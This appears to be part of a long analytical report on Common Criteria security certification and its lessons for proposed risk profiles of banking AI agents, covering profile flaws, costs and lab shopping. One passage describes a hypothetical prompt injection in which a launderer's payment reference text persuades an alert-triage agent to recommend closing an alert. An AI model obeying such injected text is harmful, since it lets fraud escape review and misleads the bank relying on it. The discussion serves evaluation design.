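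Microsoft had a reasonable defense. The evaluation included functions it had submitted beyond CAPP's requirements, including file encryption, a directory service and VPN software. Shapiro had not examined these additions when he wrote the post. They lengthened the list of functions, but a buyer still had to check which attackers those functions were supposed to stop. Microsoft also had no better profile to choose. Shapiro conceded that CAPP was the most complete one then standardized for operating systems, and that commercial Unix systems were in the same position. Jarvis (2004) pointed out in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that profiles were optional and took independent groups a great deal of time and effort. They had not caught on as most of their backers probably expected.

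Even so, CAPP remained in use for years. *Microsoft Windows Security*, from Microsoft Press, reports that Windows XP, Windows Server 2003 and Windows Vista Enterprise all earned EAL4+ certificates under it. When more certificates appeared, TaoSecurity's blog post *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) repeated Shapiro's main point that the profile is what matters. NSA had taken CAPP's requirements from a 1985 Orange Book class, so the certificates of four versions of Windows were limited by a view of computing that predates the web.

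A weak profile does even more damage under exact conformance, because vendors cannot add security claims to cover what the profile leaves out. Microsoft could add functions to CAPP, but Cisco could not add security claims to the network device profile.

### How profiles go wrong

Punit Patel, who evaluated network and server products at a NIAP-accredited laboratory between 2019 and 2021, describes many of the relevant problems in *SoK*, published in October 2026. The paper draws on that experience, the standard, its evaluation methodology, published Security Targets and earlier research to sort recurring failures into nine classes. Patel included a failure only if it recurred across vendors and product categories, surfaced at an identifiable step of the evaluator's work, and could have been prevented by a product team. Because of client confidentiality, Patel left out cases from the laboratory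 and took every named example from the public record.

This is one evaluator's view, from one laboratory under one national scheme, and Patel makes no claim about how often each failure occurs. The taxonomy is useful for understanding how evaluations fail but almost useless for estimating rates. The third condition for inclusion also biases it toward mistakes by vendors rather than by the people who write profiles. Classes E1, on scoping, and E2, on conformance, are still directly relevant here.

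Every profile has to assume that some threats will not arise. A firewall cannot prevent its own theft, so its profile may reasonably assume a locked room. CAPP's assumptions were a defect because they excluded the conditions in which most people would use Windows. NSA stated them plainly on the first page of the profile's introduction, but a buyer who saw only "EAL4" would not have known to look there.

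**Functions assigned to the operational environment.** In class E1, the evaluation boundary is in the wrong place. A boundary that is too wide requires the vendor to produce evidence about third-party components it does not control, while one that is too narrow leaves out parts that customers rely on. Patel's subtlest case is a Security Target that assigns security functions to the environment. If a company directory authenticates the users, for example, the evaluation assumes that authentication works and nobody tests it. Each such decision may be sensible, but enough of them leave little to evaluate. Patel attributes bad boundaries to marketing departments that want to certify as much as possible and to consultants who want the smallest claim that will pass.

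Public documents contain traces of this. The revision history of a 2015 Security Target from the Canadian scheme records that the vendor expanded the boundary after the certifier objected. Red Hat's 2009 Security Target for its JBoss server software shows that the boundary grew and shrank during the evaluation.

E1 concerns the vendor's document, but people who write profiles can make the same mistake for a whole category of products. The usual answer is that another evaluation can cover the missing part. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an operating system that depends on a firewall, which a laboratory can evaluate separately. That works only if the buyer has such a firewall and sets it up properly.

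Careful authors can avoid the problem. AppSW-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Agent Applications* (2022), which despite its title covers ordinary enterprise software and not AI agents, lets an application rely on its platform to check digital certificates, but the evaluator must test that function whether the application or the platform performs it.

A profile can set requirements that vendors already meet. NSA designed CAPP to be equivalent to the Orange Book's C2 class, and SAIC had already evaluated Windows NT 4.0 against C2, so Windows 2000 faced roughly the same core requirements as its predecessor. Microsoft does not seem to have caused this, since NSA wrote the profile and took the requirements from the government's own older criteria. Patel describes a more general pressure in the same direction, which is that authors write tests for a whole product category and so tend to test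 for what every product can do.

Class E2 covers the opposite problem, a product that cannot do what its profile requires. The product may lack a mandatory feature, or the vendor may have claimed an encryption option that the software never implemented. Sometimes the profile was meant for a self-contained appliance and the product is software that depends on a host computer. The evaluation then waits for a new release, or the vendor changes its claims or gives up. Patel blames vendors for choosing a profile to get into a market before comparing it with their product. That is plausible, but a mismatch can also mean that the profile is wrong. Patel's public evidence for E2 is two cases that ended with NIAP issuing a decision about the profile, and an outsider can find it hard to tell whether such a decision corrects an error or makes a concession.

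**No profile**

Sun and colleagues counted the profiles and certified products on the Common Criteria's public portal in December 2021, when it listed 1,619 certified products.

| Category | Current profiles | Certified products |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and smart cards | 84 | 571 |
| Network devices | 13 | 232 |
| Multifunction printers | 5 | 229 |
| Firewalls and other boundary protection | 42 | 46 |
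| Intrusion detection | 0 | 9 |

Intrusion detection had 17 expired profiles and no current one, so vendors had certified nine products against claims they had chosen themselves. Cisco's 2025 evaluation used an intrusion-prevention module, so that gap has at least partly closed. Sun and colleagues list AI systems, blockchain and the Internet of Things only as potential categories. Cost is one reason for such gaps. AppSW-iTC decided not to specifically address consumer apps because it did not believe their makers could support the cost and time that evaluations had historically required.

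### How technical communities repair profiles

The main fix has been to change who writes profiles. For a collaborative Protection Profile, vendors, laboratories, government schemes and academics agree on the requirements and tests in an international technical community (iTC). The community for dedicated security components, DSC-iTC, lists Google, Samsung, two testing laboratories, and the US and UK schemes among its contributors. Network iTC, the community behind the network device profile, published a draft of its test document for public review on September 5, 2014, and had an internal revision ready by October 13.

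Vendors and schemes have a good case for working this way. Engineers know what their hardware can do, and evaluators know which tests they can run. The schemes represent government buyers and can withhold their approval. If several schemes approve the same profile, a vendor can use one evaluation in several markets. Government authorship does not guarantee quality either. NSA wrote CAPP and took comments from outside reviewers, but the profile still did not suit the internet.

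Companies help set the requirements they will have to meet, which is a concern because a requirement that none of the participating vendors satisfies will have few supporters. The lists of contributors show that authorship is shared. Comparing collaborative profiles with older ones for the same kind of product would give much stronger evidence of whether vendor involvement affects the requirements.

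The second repair is the Technical Decision, a published ruling that clarifies or changes a profile between editions. Someone, often a laboratory or vendor during an evaluation, asks what a requirement means or reports that it does not work. The scheme or the technical community then publishes the issue, a resolution and the reasons for it. NIAP's decisions carry the prefix TD.

The rules on destroying cryptographic keys show why this is useful. A device must erase a key when it no longer needs it, and the vendor must demonstrate that it does. On older storage, software could simply overwrite the key with zeros. Flash memory spreads its writes over many cells so that none wears out early (wear leveling), so a command to overwrite the key may put the zeros in a new place and leave the old copy intact. The vendor can truthfully report that its software erased the key while the key is still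 on the chip. The profile writers had asked for the right thing, but in a form that common hardware could not satisfy, and fixing this took more than one attempt. NIAP addressed the problem in TD0057 in 2015 and returned to key destruction in 2016 with TD0130, this time for the network device profile.

The network device profile required a device to store its own audit records, but at least one shipping product had nowhere to store them. NIAP settled the matter in 2021 with TD0592, a decision about the profile. Local storage matters because a device that only sends its records elsewhere can lose them when the connection fails. The requirement continued to cause problems. In 2024, Network iTC had to clarify a test in which the evaluator checks the log "during interruption", because the text was unclear about what was being interrupted. In June 2025, Network iTC (2025) issued another decision,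 on a mandatory log entry for changes to the local audit settings.

Corrections like these are frequent. Network iTC's *Network Device Technical Decisions* lists twenty that the community published between April 2024 and March 2025, nearly all about version 3.0e of the profile and its tests. Profile writers later incorporate the decisions into a new edition, as the revision history of NIAP's *Protection Profile for Application Software* (2025) shows for 2019 and 2021.

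The titles of the twenty decisions suggest that most correct tests, definitions or wording, one widens the scope of the firewall module, and none adds a threat. This is to be expected, because the process starts with questions from people trying to complete an evaluation. A laboratory will notice a test it cannot run, but it has no particular reason to ask why the profile ignores a certain kind of attacker. Technical Decisions would probably have corrected CAPP's wording without changing its assumption that users are friendly.

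### Does the agent profile repeat the Windows assumption?

Agents could need a very large number of domain templates. The draft by Hsu and colleagues has an open list of 52 use cases, each of which is split further by the customers it serves, the sensitivity of the data, the cost of failure and the jurisdiction. With three customer groups, three levels of sensitivity and ten jurisdictions, 52 use cases become 4,680 domains, before accounting for the cost of failure. Many of these domains could share a template, and add-on modules could handle some of the variation. Still, chips and smart cards had only 84 current profiles after more than two decades of the Common Criteria.

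Hsu and colleagues standardize only the headings, so in most domains the bank that makes the claim will also write the requirements, at least at first. Where shared templates exist, they will still need something like Technical Decisions. Hsu and colleagues already expect committees to spend time on disputes over the boundaries between action classes.

The ARP also leaves out the adequacy of cybersecurity, along with fairness, explainability, data governance and consumer compliance, on the grounds that each has its own framework. For banks this is a fair point. Hsu and colleagues cite the Cyber Risk Institute's catalogue of controls, which they describe as the industry's reference standard for cyber and operational risk. A second, weaker cybersecurity assessment inside the ARP might only add cost and confusion.

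Hsu and colleagues leave the security of the systems around the agent to others, which only partly repeats the Windows assumption. NSA assumed in CAPP that users would cooperate, whereas Hsu and colleagues test for hostile inputs and include isolated credentials and restrictions on network traffic in their catalogue of controls. Their exclusion is more like the Common Criteria's treatment of the operational environment than CAPP's assumption of benign users.

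An ARP also has the same weakness as the operational environment. Its minimum fields do not include the result of a cybersecurity assessment, so an outside reader cannot tell whether anyone did one. A business partner might take a Level 3 profile as proof that an agent cannot move money. But an attacker who stole an administrator's credentials could change the agent's permissions, and the profile would contain no evidence about how hard that is.

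The exclusion also affects the ranking of actions. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their low ranking of read access does not account for leaks and theft through security flaws. A bank cannot undo a leak of customer records, so a reader who looks only at the action class and not at the separate data sensitivity entry would underestimate the risk.

Hostile customers are a harder problem, even inside the ARP's scope. The agent that sorts money-laundering alerts investigates people who may have a strong reason to deceive it. Suppose a launderer writes text in a payment's reference field that persuades the agent to recommend closing the alert. The agent is allowed to make recommendations, so it has attempted nothing prohibited. If the alert belongs to its domain, and the agent invents no facts and handles customer data properly, it passes all four floors in the example.

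Level 2 testing should include this kind of attack, and the profile would report the results. But a bad result would not necessarily stop the bank from issuing the profile, because the example sets no minimum for resistance to manipulation. A domain template could add one, depending on who writes it and whether they can define such a requirement for learned behavior at all.

### Which domain templates will come first?

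If banks and vendors supply most of the authors for an industry group's shared domain templates, and no regulator dictates the order, the first templates will probably cover internal software development and the triage of routine money-laundering alerts. These are the two worked examples in Hsu and colleagues' draft. Many institutions do this work in broadly similar ways, and in both examples a person approves the consequential step. Common Criteria profiles also cluster in established product categories. Templates for unusual products, small markets and chains of agents that cross several institutions will come later, if anyone pays for them.

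Early templates will probably require read-only access, complete logs and human approval, because the banks in the room will already have them. They will probably omit or leave vague:

- attacks on the systems around the agent, which the ARP excludes from the start
- customers who set out to manipulate the agent, beyond a general test for hidden instructions
- numerical thresholds that some of the founding members would fail, such as the share of planted errors that human reviewers must catch

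The first omission is the safest prediction, since the draft already leaves that item out. The order of the templates is much less certain. The Responsible AI Institute plans to begin its finance program with autonomous commerce and payments, and Singapore's safeguards also address agents that initiate payments, so a template for moving money could come early. A regulator that wrote the first template itself, or an insurer that had already paid for an agent's mistakes, would have less reason to accept what banks already do. If the first published template sets a numerical floor for resistance to manipulation and requires evidence of a cybersecurity assessment, the forecast will be wrong about the most important omissions.

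## What does an evaluation cost, and how long does it take?

In the 2000s, a typical Common Criteria evaluation cost about $250,000 and took one to two years. A laboratory could sometimes run the tests in a few weeks. Much of the remaining time was spent writing documents, agreeing on what the evaluation covered, fixing the product and waiting for reviewers. The cost of evaluating an agent against a profile will depend largely on how much of that other work is still required.

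### Slow from the start

Evaluations were slow even before the Common Criteria. Under the Orange Book, teams from the US government and its research centers did the evaluations themselves. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, counts 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998. The teams never finished more than four in a year before 1992.

Many vendors' security staff had helped shape the criteria and thought they knew what a product needed to pass. A draft had cited IBM's RACF as a candidate for class C2, but evaluators rated it one class lower in 1984. Discussion at the time centered on RACF's failure to clear old data from storage before reuse. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the product too much.

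Other disputes were about wording. The criteria required access controls on "named objects", and it was unclear whether these included the channels that programs use to exchange data. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries. Evaluators also began to insist on design documents that the criteria barely mentioned for the lower classes, because they could not understand the products without them. Vendors hired people to write these documents, mainly to satisfy the evaluators, and the vendors' developers did not work from them.

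### What vendors paid and how long they waited

Published durations differ partly because vendors and laboratories measure different periods. According to GAO, vendors count from the day they decide to seek a certificate to the day they receive it. Laboratories count from when the contract is signed to the end of testing, which leaves out much of the preparation and the scheme's final review.

The figures also come from people in different positions. *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)* (Larsen, Burton and colleagues, 2006) reports a study of the US scheme done for the Defense Department. FCW's *GAO*, a news story from April 2006, quotes a Cisco executive and the laboratory director at atsec, a testing company. Jackson's *The Common Criteria* (2007) reports on research by Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations for a vendor.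 CCEVS's *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation* is the US scheme's own list of work in progress in January 2009. Young's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, an undated university lecture, gives figures by level but names no source.

| Date | Source | Time | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | Larsen and colleagues | Not given | $30,000 to $1 million or more | Evaluations in general |
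| March 2006 | GAO | About 6 months | Not given | The vendor's documents, before testing |
| April 2006 | FCW, quoting Cisco | 10 to 18 months | Not given | The whole process |
| April 2006 | FCW, quoting atsec | 2 to 4 weeks | Not given | Testing, at its fastest |
| 2007 | Jackson, on Smith | Up to 2 years | $250,000 | A typical evaluation |
| January 2009 | CCEVS | About 12 months | Not given | An Alcatel-Lucent firewall at EAL4+, from kickoff to expected completion |
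| January 2009 | CCEVS | Nearly 24 months | Not given | AppDetective Pro, a software product at EAL2+, from kickoff to expected completion |
| Undated | Young | 4 to 6 months | $100,000 to $170,000 | EAL2 |
| Undated | Young | 1 to 2 years | $300,000 to $750,000 | EAL4 |
| October 2026 | *SoK* | Months to years | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Evaluations in general |

Evaluations at higher levels generally cost more, but the level is a poor predictor of how long a particular product will take. AppDetective Pro was being evaluated at a lower level than the firewall but was due to take twice as long. Both evaluations were already two or three months behind schedule.

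GAO also collected laboratories' figures for the cost and duration of evaluations at EAL2 to EAL4. Its charts stop at $350,000 and 25 months, so the highest cost was well below the $1 million that Larsen and colleagues mention. Part of the difference may be the vendor's own spending, which a laboratory would not see.

A vendor's spending beyond the laboratory's fee could be large. It covered documents, engineers to fix what the evaluators found, and often consultants. NIAP officials told GAO that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Smith found that aiming for EAL4 instead of EAL2 could double a product's development time. Larsen and colleagues found that little of the documentation was part of normal development. The standard specifies only what information the evaluator needs, but laboratories frequently also dictated the format, so vendors rewrote material they already had.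 A vendor that kept its documents up to date could expect its next evaluation to be faster and cheaper.

Most of the detailed figures predate the American switch to exact conformance, which probably made evaluations cheaper by requiring less. Cisco's evaluators in 2025, for example, did not need evidence of the company's own testing. Lipner reports that in 2014 the US scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost and limited them to tests of specific features. atsec's *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013) says that a lower cost comes from less work, which means less scrutiny and less assurance.

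### Why evaluations stall

Narrower evaluations still stall. *SoK*, written by the former evaluator Patel, ranks scoping mistakes discovered late among the most expensive problems to fix. The TOE boundary determines the tests, guidance and claims, so when the vendor moves it, the laboratory has to rework its test plans and the vendor has to reissue the Security Target.

Some false claims emerge only during testing. In Patel's example, a Security Target lists twelve cipher suites (combinations of encryption algorithms), but the device offers only nine. Usually someone copied the list from an earlier version or a specification sheet without meaning to mislead. Testing of that function stops, the vendor amends the Security Target, and the amendment reopens the review. Vendors could avoid this by running the laboratory's check on their own build first.

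Producing evidence causes delays for both vendors and laboratories. One laboratory told GAO that all 90 products it had evaluated had flaws in their documentation. Laboratories have to keep network recordings and screenshots for hundreds of tests, each tied to an exact build. If the vendor changes the build halfway through, weeks of recordings may become useless.

Cryptography makes the vendor more dependent on other companies. NIAP requires a separate validation certificate for each encryption algorithm that NIST has a program to validate. A certificate earned on a different processor, or before the latest patch, does not count, and the laboratory cannot substitute extra tests. The vendor also has to show where the device's random numbers come from, and the source is often a licensed chip component whose supplier will not document it.

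Finally, the scheme needs validators to review the work. NIAP lost about four government validators and six contractors in fiscal year 2005, and GAO reported that a new validator needed 12 to 24 months to become proficient. Many validators were near retirement, and recent graduates were not attracted to the job. Meanwhile, the number of products in evaluation grew from about 20 in fiscal year 2002 to 142 in February 2006.

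NIAP lacked the money to hire more people. Vendors paid the laboratories, so the laboratories could use the income from additional evaluations to hire staff. NIAP's reviews brought in no such income, and it was planning to seek legislation that would let it recover their cost. According to FCW, a Defense Department official wrote in response to GAO's report that her department and NIST had cut support for NIAP to fund other priorities. GAO warned of a backlog but did not measure one, while Larsen and colleagues concluded that the growth in evaluations was already overloading the validators.

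### What the delays did to buyers

GAO surveyed 24 federal agencies, 18 of which had bought evaluated products. Ten of the 18 had difficulty acquiring them. All ten said products on the list of evaluated products were not the latest versions, and seven said products they needed were not on the list.

A Symantec executive said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that buyers therefore had to choose between an evaluated product that was obsolete or in need of an update and a current one that nobody had evaluated. Starting evaluation earlier would have helped. One vendor in GAO's review had entered evaluation before releasing its product, and atsec's laboratory director said that evaluation could run in parallel with development. But NIAP's director told Route Fifty that the scheme wanted a finished product, which is understandable because evaluators who start early may have to repeat their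 work when the product changes.

The shortage of products eased as NIAP's list grew from about 20 evaluated products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006. Agencies could also buy products that other countries had certified. However, the longer list did not solve the problem of old versions.

### Did cost keep small vendors out?

The cost of evaluation probably kept some vendors out, but the evidence is mostly testimony. In interviews by Larsen and colleagues, 14 comments said evaluations cost too much, three said the cost was acceptable, and seven said small companies were at a real disadvantage. A Gartner analyst told FCW that vendors with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million had trouble affording evaluation, while large vendors could spend millions. At Smith's figure of $250,000, one evaluation would take 2.5% of a year's revenue at the bottom of that range and 0.5% at the top.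 That is a lot for a single product, especially if the vendor has no government customer yet.

Smith's data on 860 evaluations between 1984 and 2005 are more systematic. Only 30% of participating vendors had ever put more than one product through evaluation, and about 49% appeared to have dropped out since 2002, even after Smith allowed for mergers and business failures. These figures suggest that many vendors did not find evaluation worth repeating, but they do not establish that the vendors that left were small or that they left because of cost. Smith also found that agencies could evade the purchasing rule fairly easily, which would have made a certificate less valuable to vendors of any size.

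Open-source projects had the further problem that they often had no company to pay for evaluation. Larsen and colleagues considered the cost a possible barrier to such software. A project with a commercial sponsor could overcome that barrier, as when Red Hat put its open-source JBoss server through evaluation.

### What agent profiles might cost

Hsu and colleagues expect ARPs to be inexpensive at Levels 1 and 2 and to cost more at Level 3, with benchmarking costing the most. These are design goals, and the plan is to measure the actual effort when institutions compile their first Level 1 profiles. The plan also includes an agreed exit if producing ARPs proves expensive and offers few economies of scale.

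Level 1 looks affordable for a large bank, even on pessimistic assumptions. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. If each employee had one agent whose profile lasted a month, as in the draft's examples, and a named owner spent 15 minutes on each renewal, the renewals would take 60,000 hours a year, or roughly 30 full-time jobs. However, 15 minutes may not be enough for a careful review.

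Level 2 is less clearly cheap, because the bank has to connect the test software to its own systems, build the scenarios and run them repeatedly. Much of this is a setup cost, which a bank with hundreds of similar agents could spread much more widely than a bank with three. Small banks could therefore be at a disadvantage, as small vendors are under the Common Criteria. Hsu and colleagues suggest that shared benchmarks might help banks that lack the resources to evaluate agents themselves.

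The short validity period becomes a serious problem at Level 3. Schellman says AIUC-1 certification takes four to eight weeks, but this is an industry figure for a different standard and may describe well-prepared applicants. If a Level 3 assessment took as long and its result lasted one month, the profile could expire before the assessor finished renewing it. A bank with 100 such agents would need up to 1,200 assessments a year. By comparison, the entire US Common Criteria scheme was taking in five to seven products a month in 2006.

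Hsu and colleagues propose two ways to reduce that number. Some changes require only partial retesting. An assessor can also verify a shared platform once, and the agents built on it can then rely on its controls and keep their own Level 1 profiles. The second method could save a lot of money, but it verifies only that the platform keeps its agents contained and provides no independent evidence that any of them does its job well.

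### How much can automation save?

The idea that software would make evaluation cheaper is at least twenty years old. In Larsen and colleagues' interviews, the most common request about testing was for a standard, government-funded set of automated analysis tools. Larsen and colleagues agreed that such tools could make evaluations cheaper, more thorough and more consistent, but nobody had yet assembled a set.

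The case for automation is stronger for agents because they are already software that takes instructions and produces logs, so a program can run thousands of test scenarios overnight. Automation is also an exception to atsec's rule that lower cost means less scrutiny, because it makes the same scrutiny cheaper. Under the ARP, software would also compile the profile, which could remove much of the document writing that burdened Common Criteria vendors.

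Faster testing alone would save much less time. If testing took four weeks of a ten-month Common Criteria evaluation, eliminating it would shorten the process by about a tenth. Slower laboratories would save more time, but the vendor would still have to write documents, fix flaws and wait for review.

For agents, several costs would remain even if both the tests and the paperwork were free:

- **Repairs.** Software can discover in seconds that the alert-triage agent's credential allows it to write to customer records. Someone at the bank then has to change the credential without breaking anything else, and test again.
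- **Evidence from suppliers.** A bank may depend on a model provider for details of what changed in a new version, much as device makers depend on chip suppliers.
- **Human approval.** To find out whether analysts really check the agent's proposals, the bank has to plant wrong ones and use the analysts' time. Hsu and colleagues also want protection for staff against punitive use of the results.
- **Independent judgment.** An assessor has to decide whether the tests were adequate and what an ambiguous result means, and then sign the report.

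### Where the queues will form

If regulators or large customers begin to require Level 3 profiles, applicants will probably have to wait for qualified people long before they have to wait for computing time. Delays are most likely in reviews that applicants do not pay for, such as a public registry's checks on samples of profiles or a committee's decisions on disputes about action classes. NIAP had this problem, and it is not yet settled who would do such work under the ARP or how to fund it.

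Assessors will also have queues, but these will come in bursts. When a major provider releases a new model, many banks may need retests in the same week. A breach of a platform's limits would also void the profile of every agent that relies on that platform. Assessment firms can hire in response to steady demand, and several are already entering the market, but they will not keep enough spare trained staff to cover the busiest weeks.

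This forecast depends on Level 3 continuing to require a person's signature and on profiles remaining valid for only a month or so. It would be wrong if regulators accepted fully automated retests after routine model updates, or if the body that oversees assessors could charge fees and train reviewers in weeks. It would also be wrong if nobody required Level 3, because there might then be too few applicants to form a queue.

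## Does it matter that the vendor picks and pays the laboratory?

Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Because evaluations are long and expensive, vendors have good reason to choose the laboratory that seems cheapest, fastest or most lenient, a practice known as lab shopping. There is little direct evidence of how often they did so. The best evidence that this kind of arrangement distorts results comes from pollution audits in India.

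### The economic argument

Certification is useful because sellers know more about their products than buyers do. In *Certification and Evaluation*, Anderson and Fuloria illustrate this problem with the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, half are worth $1,000, and buyers cannot tell which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but few owners of good cars will sell at that price. Once those owners withdraw, nearly all the remaining cars are bad and the price falls toward $1,000. If buyers trusted an inspector to identify the good cars, those cars could sell for $2,000.

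The inspector's incentives then matter a great deal. The Ware Report, a 1970 study for the US Defense Department that shaped the Orange Book, recommended that experts test a computer system on behalf of the official responsible for running it, who would decide how long and how thorough the tests should be. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) contrasts this with the Common Criteria, where the vendor chooses the laboratory and will prefer one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Laboratories compete for the vendor's business, so a strict one can expect to lose work to a lenient one unless something offsets the difference.

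The conflict would matter less if vendors paid when their products failed, but often the buyer or the buyer's customers pay instead. Anderson and Fuloria treat it as a basic principle of security economics that whoever guards a system will not work hard enough at it if someone else bears the cost of failure.

To be lenient, a laboratory also needs room for judgment. It cannot easily skip a test that the profile prescribes, but no profile can fully specify how hard to search for unknown flaws. One laboratory might spend three days on that search and another three weeks, and both could say they had followed the methodology. Of the nine classes of failure in *SoK*, Patel traces only two, including vulnerability analysis, to the evaluation model itself and not to decisions a product team controls. As with the Cisco firewall, a buyer usually cannot tell how thorough the search was.

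### The PIN terminals

The best-known example involves the terminals where shoppers enter their card PINs. In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson report buying two of the most popular British models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, on eBay. Visa had approved both. APACS, the British banks' payments association, had also approved the Ingenico, based on what it called a Common Criteria evaluation.

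The Protection Profile required a terminal to detect a tapping device or respond to it automatically. According to Anderson and Fuloria, tampering with a single terminal was supposed to cost at least $25,000. The researchers captured card details and PINs by tapping an unencrypted line inside the terminal, using a paper clip and a couple of hundred pounds' worth of recording equipment. The equipment cost less than 2% of the profile's $25,000, not counting the attacker's time and skill. Murdoch and colleagues say criminals were already carrying out similar attacks.

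The researchers sent their findings to the banks' association, Visa, the manufacturers and GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the British Common Criteria scheme, in November 2007. In February 2008, shortly before the BBC broadcast a report on the work, they also asked who had evaluated the terminals and whether anyone would withdraw the approvals. The replies were not reassuring:

- **APACS** refused to name the laboratory or release its report. It kept the approval in place, arguing that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods.
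- **Verifone**, which made the Dione terminal, also refused to say who had evaluated it.
- **Visa** did not answer the questions, and **Ingenico** did not reply.
- **GCHQ** said that the Ingenico terminal had never been certified under its scheme and that it knew nothing about the device.

In its answer, GCHQ relied on a distinction between "Common Criteria evaluated" and "Common Criteria certified" that few shoppers could have known about. It would object if someone falsely called a product "certified", but it did not object to "evaluated". A laboratory with a Common Criteria license had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. Instead, APACS had approved the terminal on the basis of the laboratory's secret report.

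The secrecy hurt people who had no say in choosing the laboratory. When customers disputed a withdrawal, banks asked courts and adjudicators to accept the certification as evidence that the customer had been careless or dishonest. Murdoch and colleagues, who had worked on such cases, say that banks often did not disclose the reports. The customer's expert then could not find out what the laboratory had tested.

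The case is weaker evidence against the Common Criteria itself than it first appears, because the scheme's review never took place. It is better evidence of what a licensed laboratory's approval can be worth when nobody checks it, though the cause is uncertain. The researchers doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could have met the profile. If they were right, that would explain why this terminal fell short, but not why the laboratory passed it. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratory was lenient, lacked the right skills or followed a narrow brief.

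### The defense, and how well it holds up

In a full certification, several safeguards discourage laboratories from lowering their standards to win business. The scheme reviews each evaluation and can revoke a laboratory's license. Under profiles like the one Cisco used, the test procedures are public, and the scheme names the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reputation to protect.

The review is a serious check on the prescribed tests. Patel says the laboratory's records should let a skeptical validator reconstruct what happened in each test. These records are less useful when the correct result is a refusal. If an evaluator types a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows encrypted traffic and then a closed connection, but not why the device refused. The validator therefore has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes. A search for unknown flaws is even harder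 to review, because a report that lists no flaws could come from a thorough search or a superficial one.

Concern for its reputation could make a laboratory stricter or more lenient. A laboratory that passes a product with an embarrassing flaw may lose the respect of government buyers, but vendors hire the laboratories, and some vendors may prefer one known for being easy to work with.

The threat of losing a license works only if the authorities are willing to carry it out. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its license by 2012. Perhaps none deserved to, but Anderson and Fuloria think the authorities were reluctant to act. In their example from the late 1990s, Britain and Germany thought French proposals for digital tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours, were insecure. France wrote a Protection Profile that suited its own industry and had an English laboratory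 evaluate it. The British government accepted the result rather than undermine confidence in a laboratory it had licensed.

Direct evidence of lab shopping is mostly anecdotal. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. Anderson and Fuloria say that the promoters of a national medical database in Iceland chose a laboratory with little relevant expertise to evaluate its Security Target. Ross Anderson is an author of all three of these critical papers, and a laboratory that loses a contract has a reason to blame its own high standards. Much better evidence would come from giving the same product to several laboratories, or from comparing how often flaws later emerge in products that different laboratories passed. Vendors could also shop among national schemes, which is a separate problem.

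None of this means governments should have kept doing the evaluations themselves. Under the Orange Book, a vendor needed a government sponsor, and an evaluation often took two or three years. Even Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons to move to commercial laboratories.

### A randomized trial in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had an audit market with much the same structure. From 1996, factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

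Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to a treatment group, for which they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
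3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to those of the colleges earned more.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors and reported paying them about 24,000 rupees on average. That was well below the estimated cost of doing the work properly, which suggests that some auditors did not take all the readings they reported. Near the end of the trial, the researchers had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of these factories too.

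Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, while the colleges reported 59%. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Factories in the treatment group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

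Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. These firms were able to report accurately, and did so more often when they had a reason to. This is the most important result for anyone designing an accreditation program, because it means the false reports did not come only from a few bad firms that a stricter entrance test would have kept out.

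The size of the effect would probably not carry over to the Common Criteria. Gujarat's regulator mostly gave the reports only a formal review, whereas schemes such as NIAP examine every evaluation. A second team can also measure the same chimney's emissions and get a fairly clear answer, but there is no comparable way to measure undiscovered software flaws. Duflo and colleagues also introduced the changes as a package, so it is impossible to tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors.

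### Website trust seals

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examines a related problem, which is who applies for a lenient certificate. In the 2000s, websites could pay TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for a seal meant to reassure visitors about privacy. The paper compared sites with and without seals in a sample of about half a million popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. For example, SiteAdvisor gave each site a new e-mail address and counted the messages that followed, and it checked downloads for spyware.

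| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

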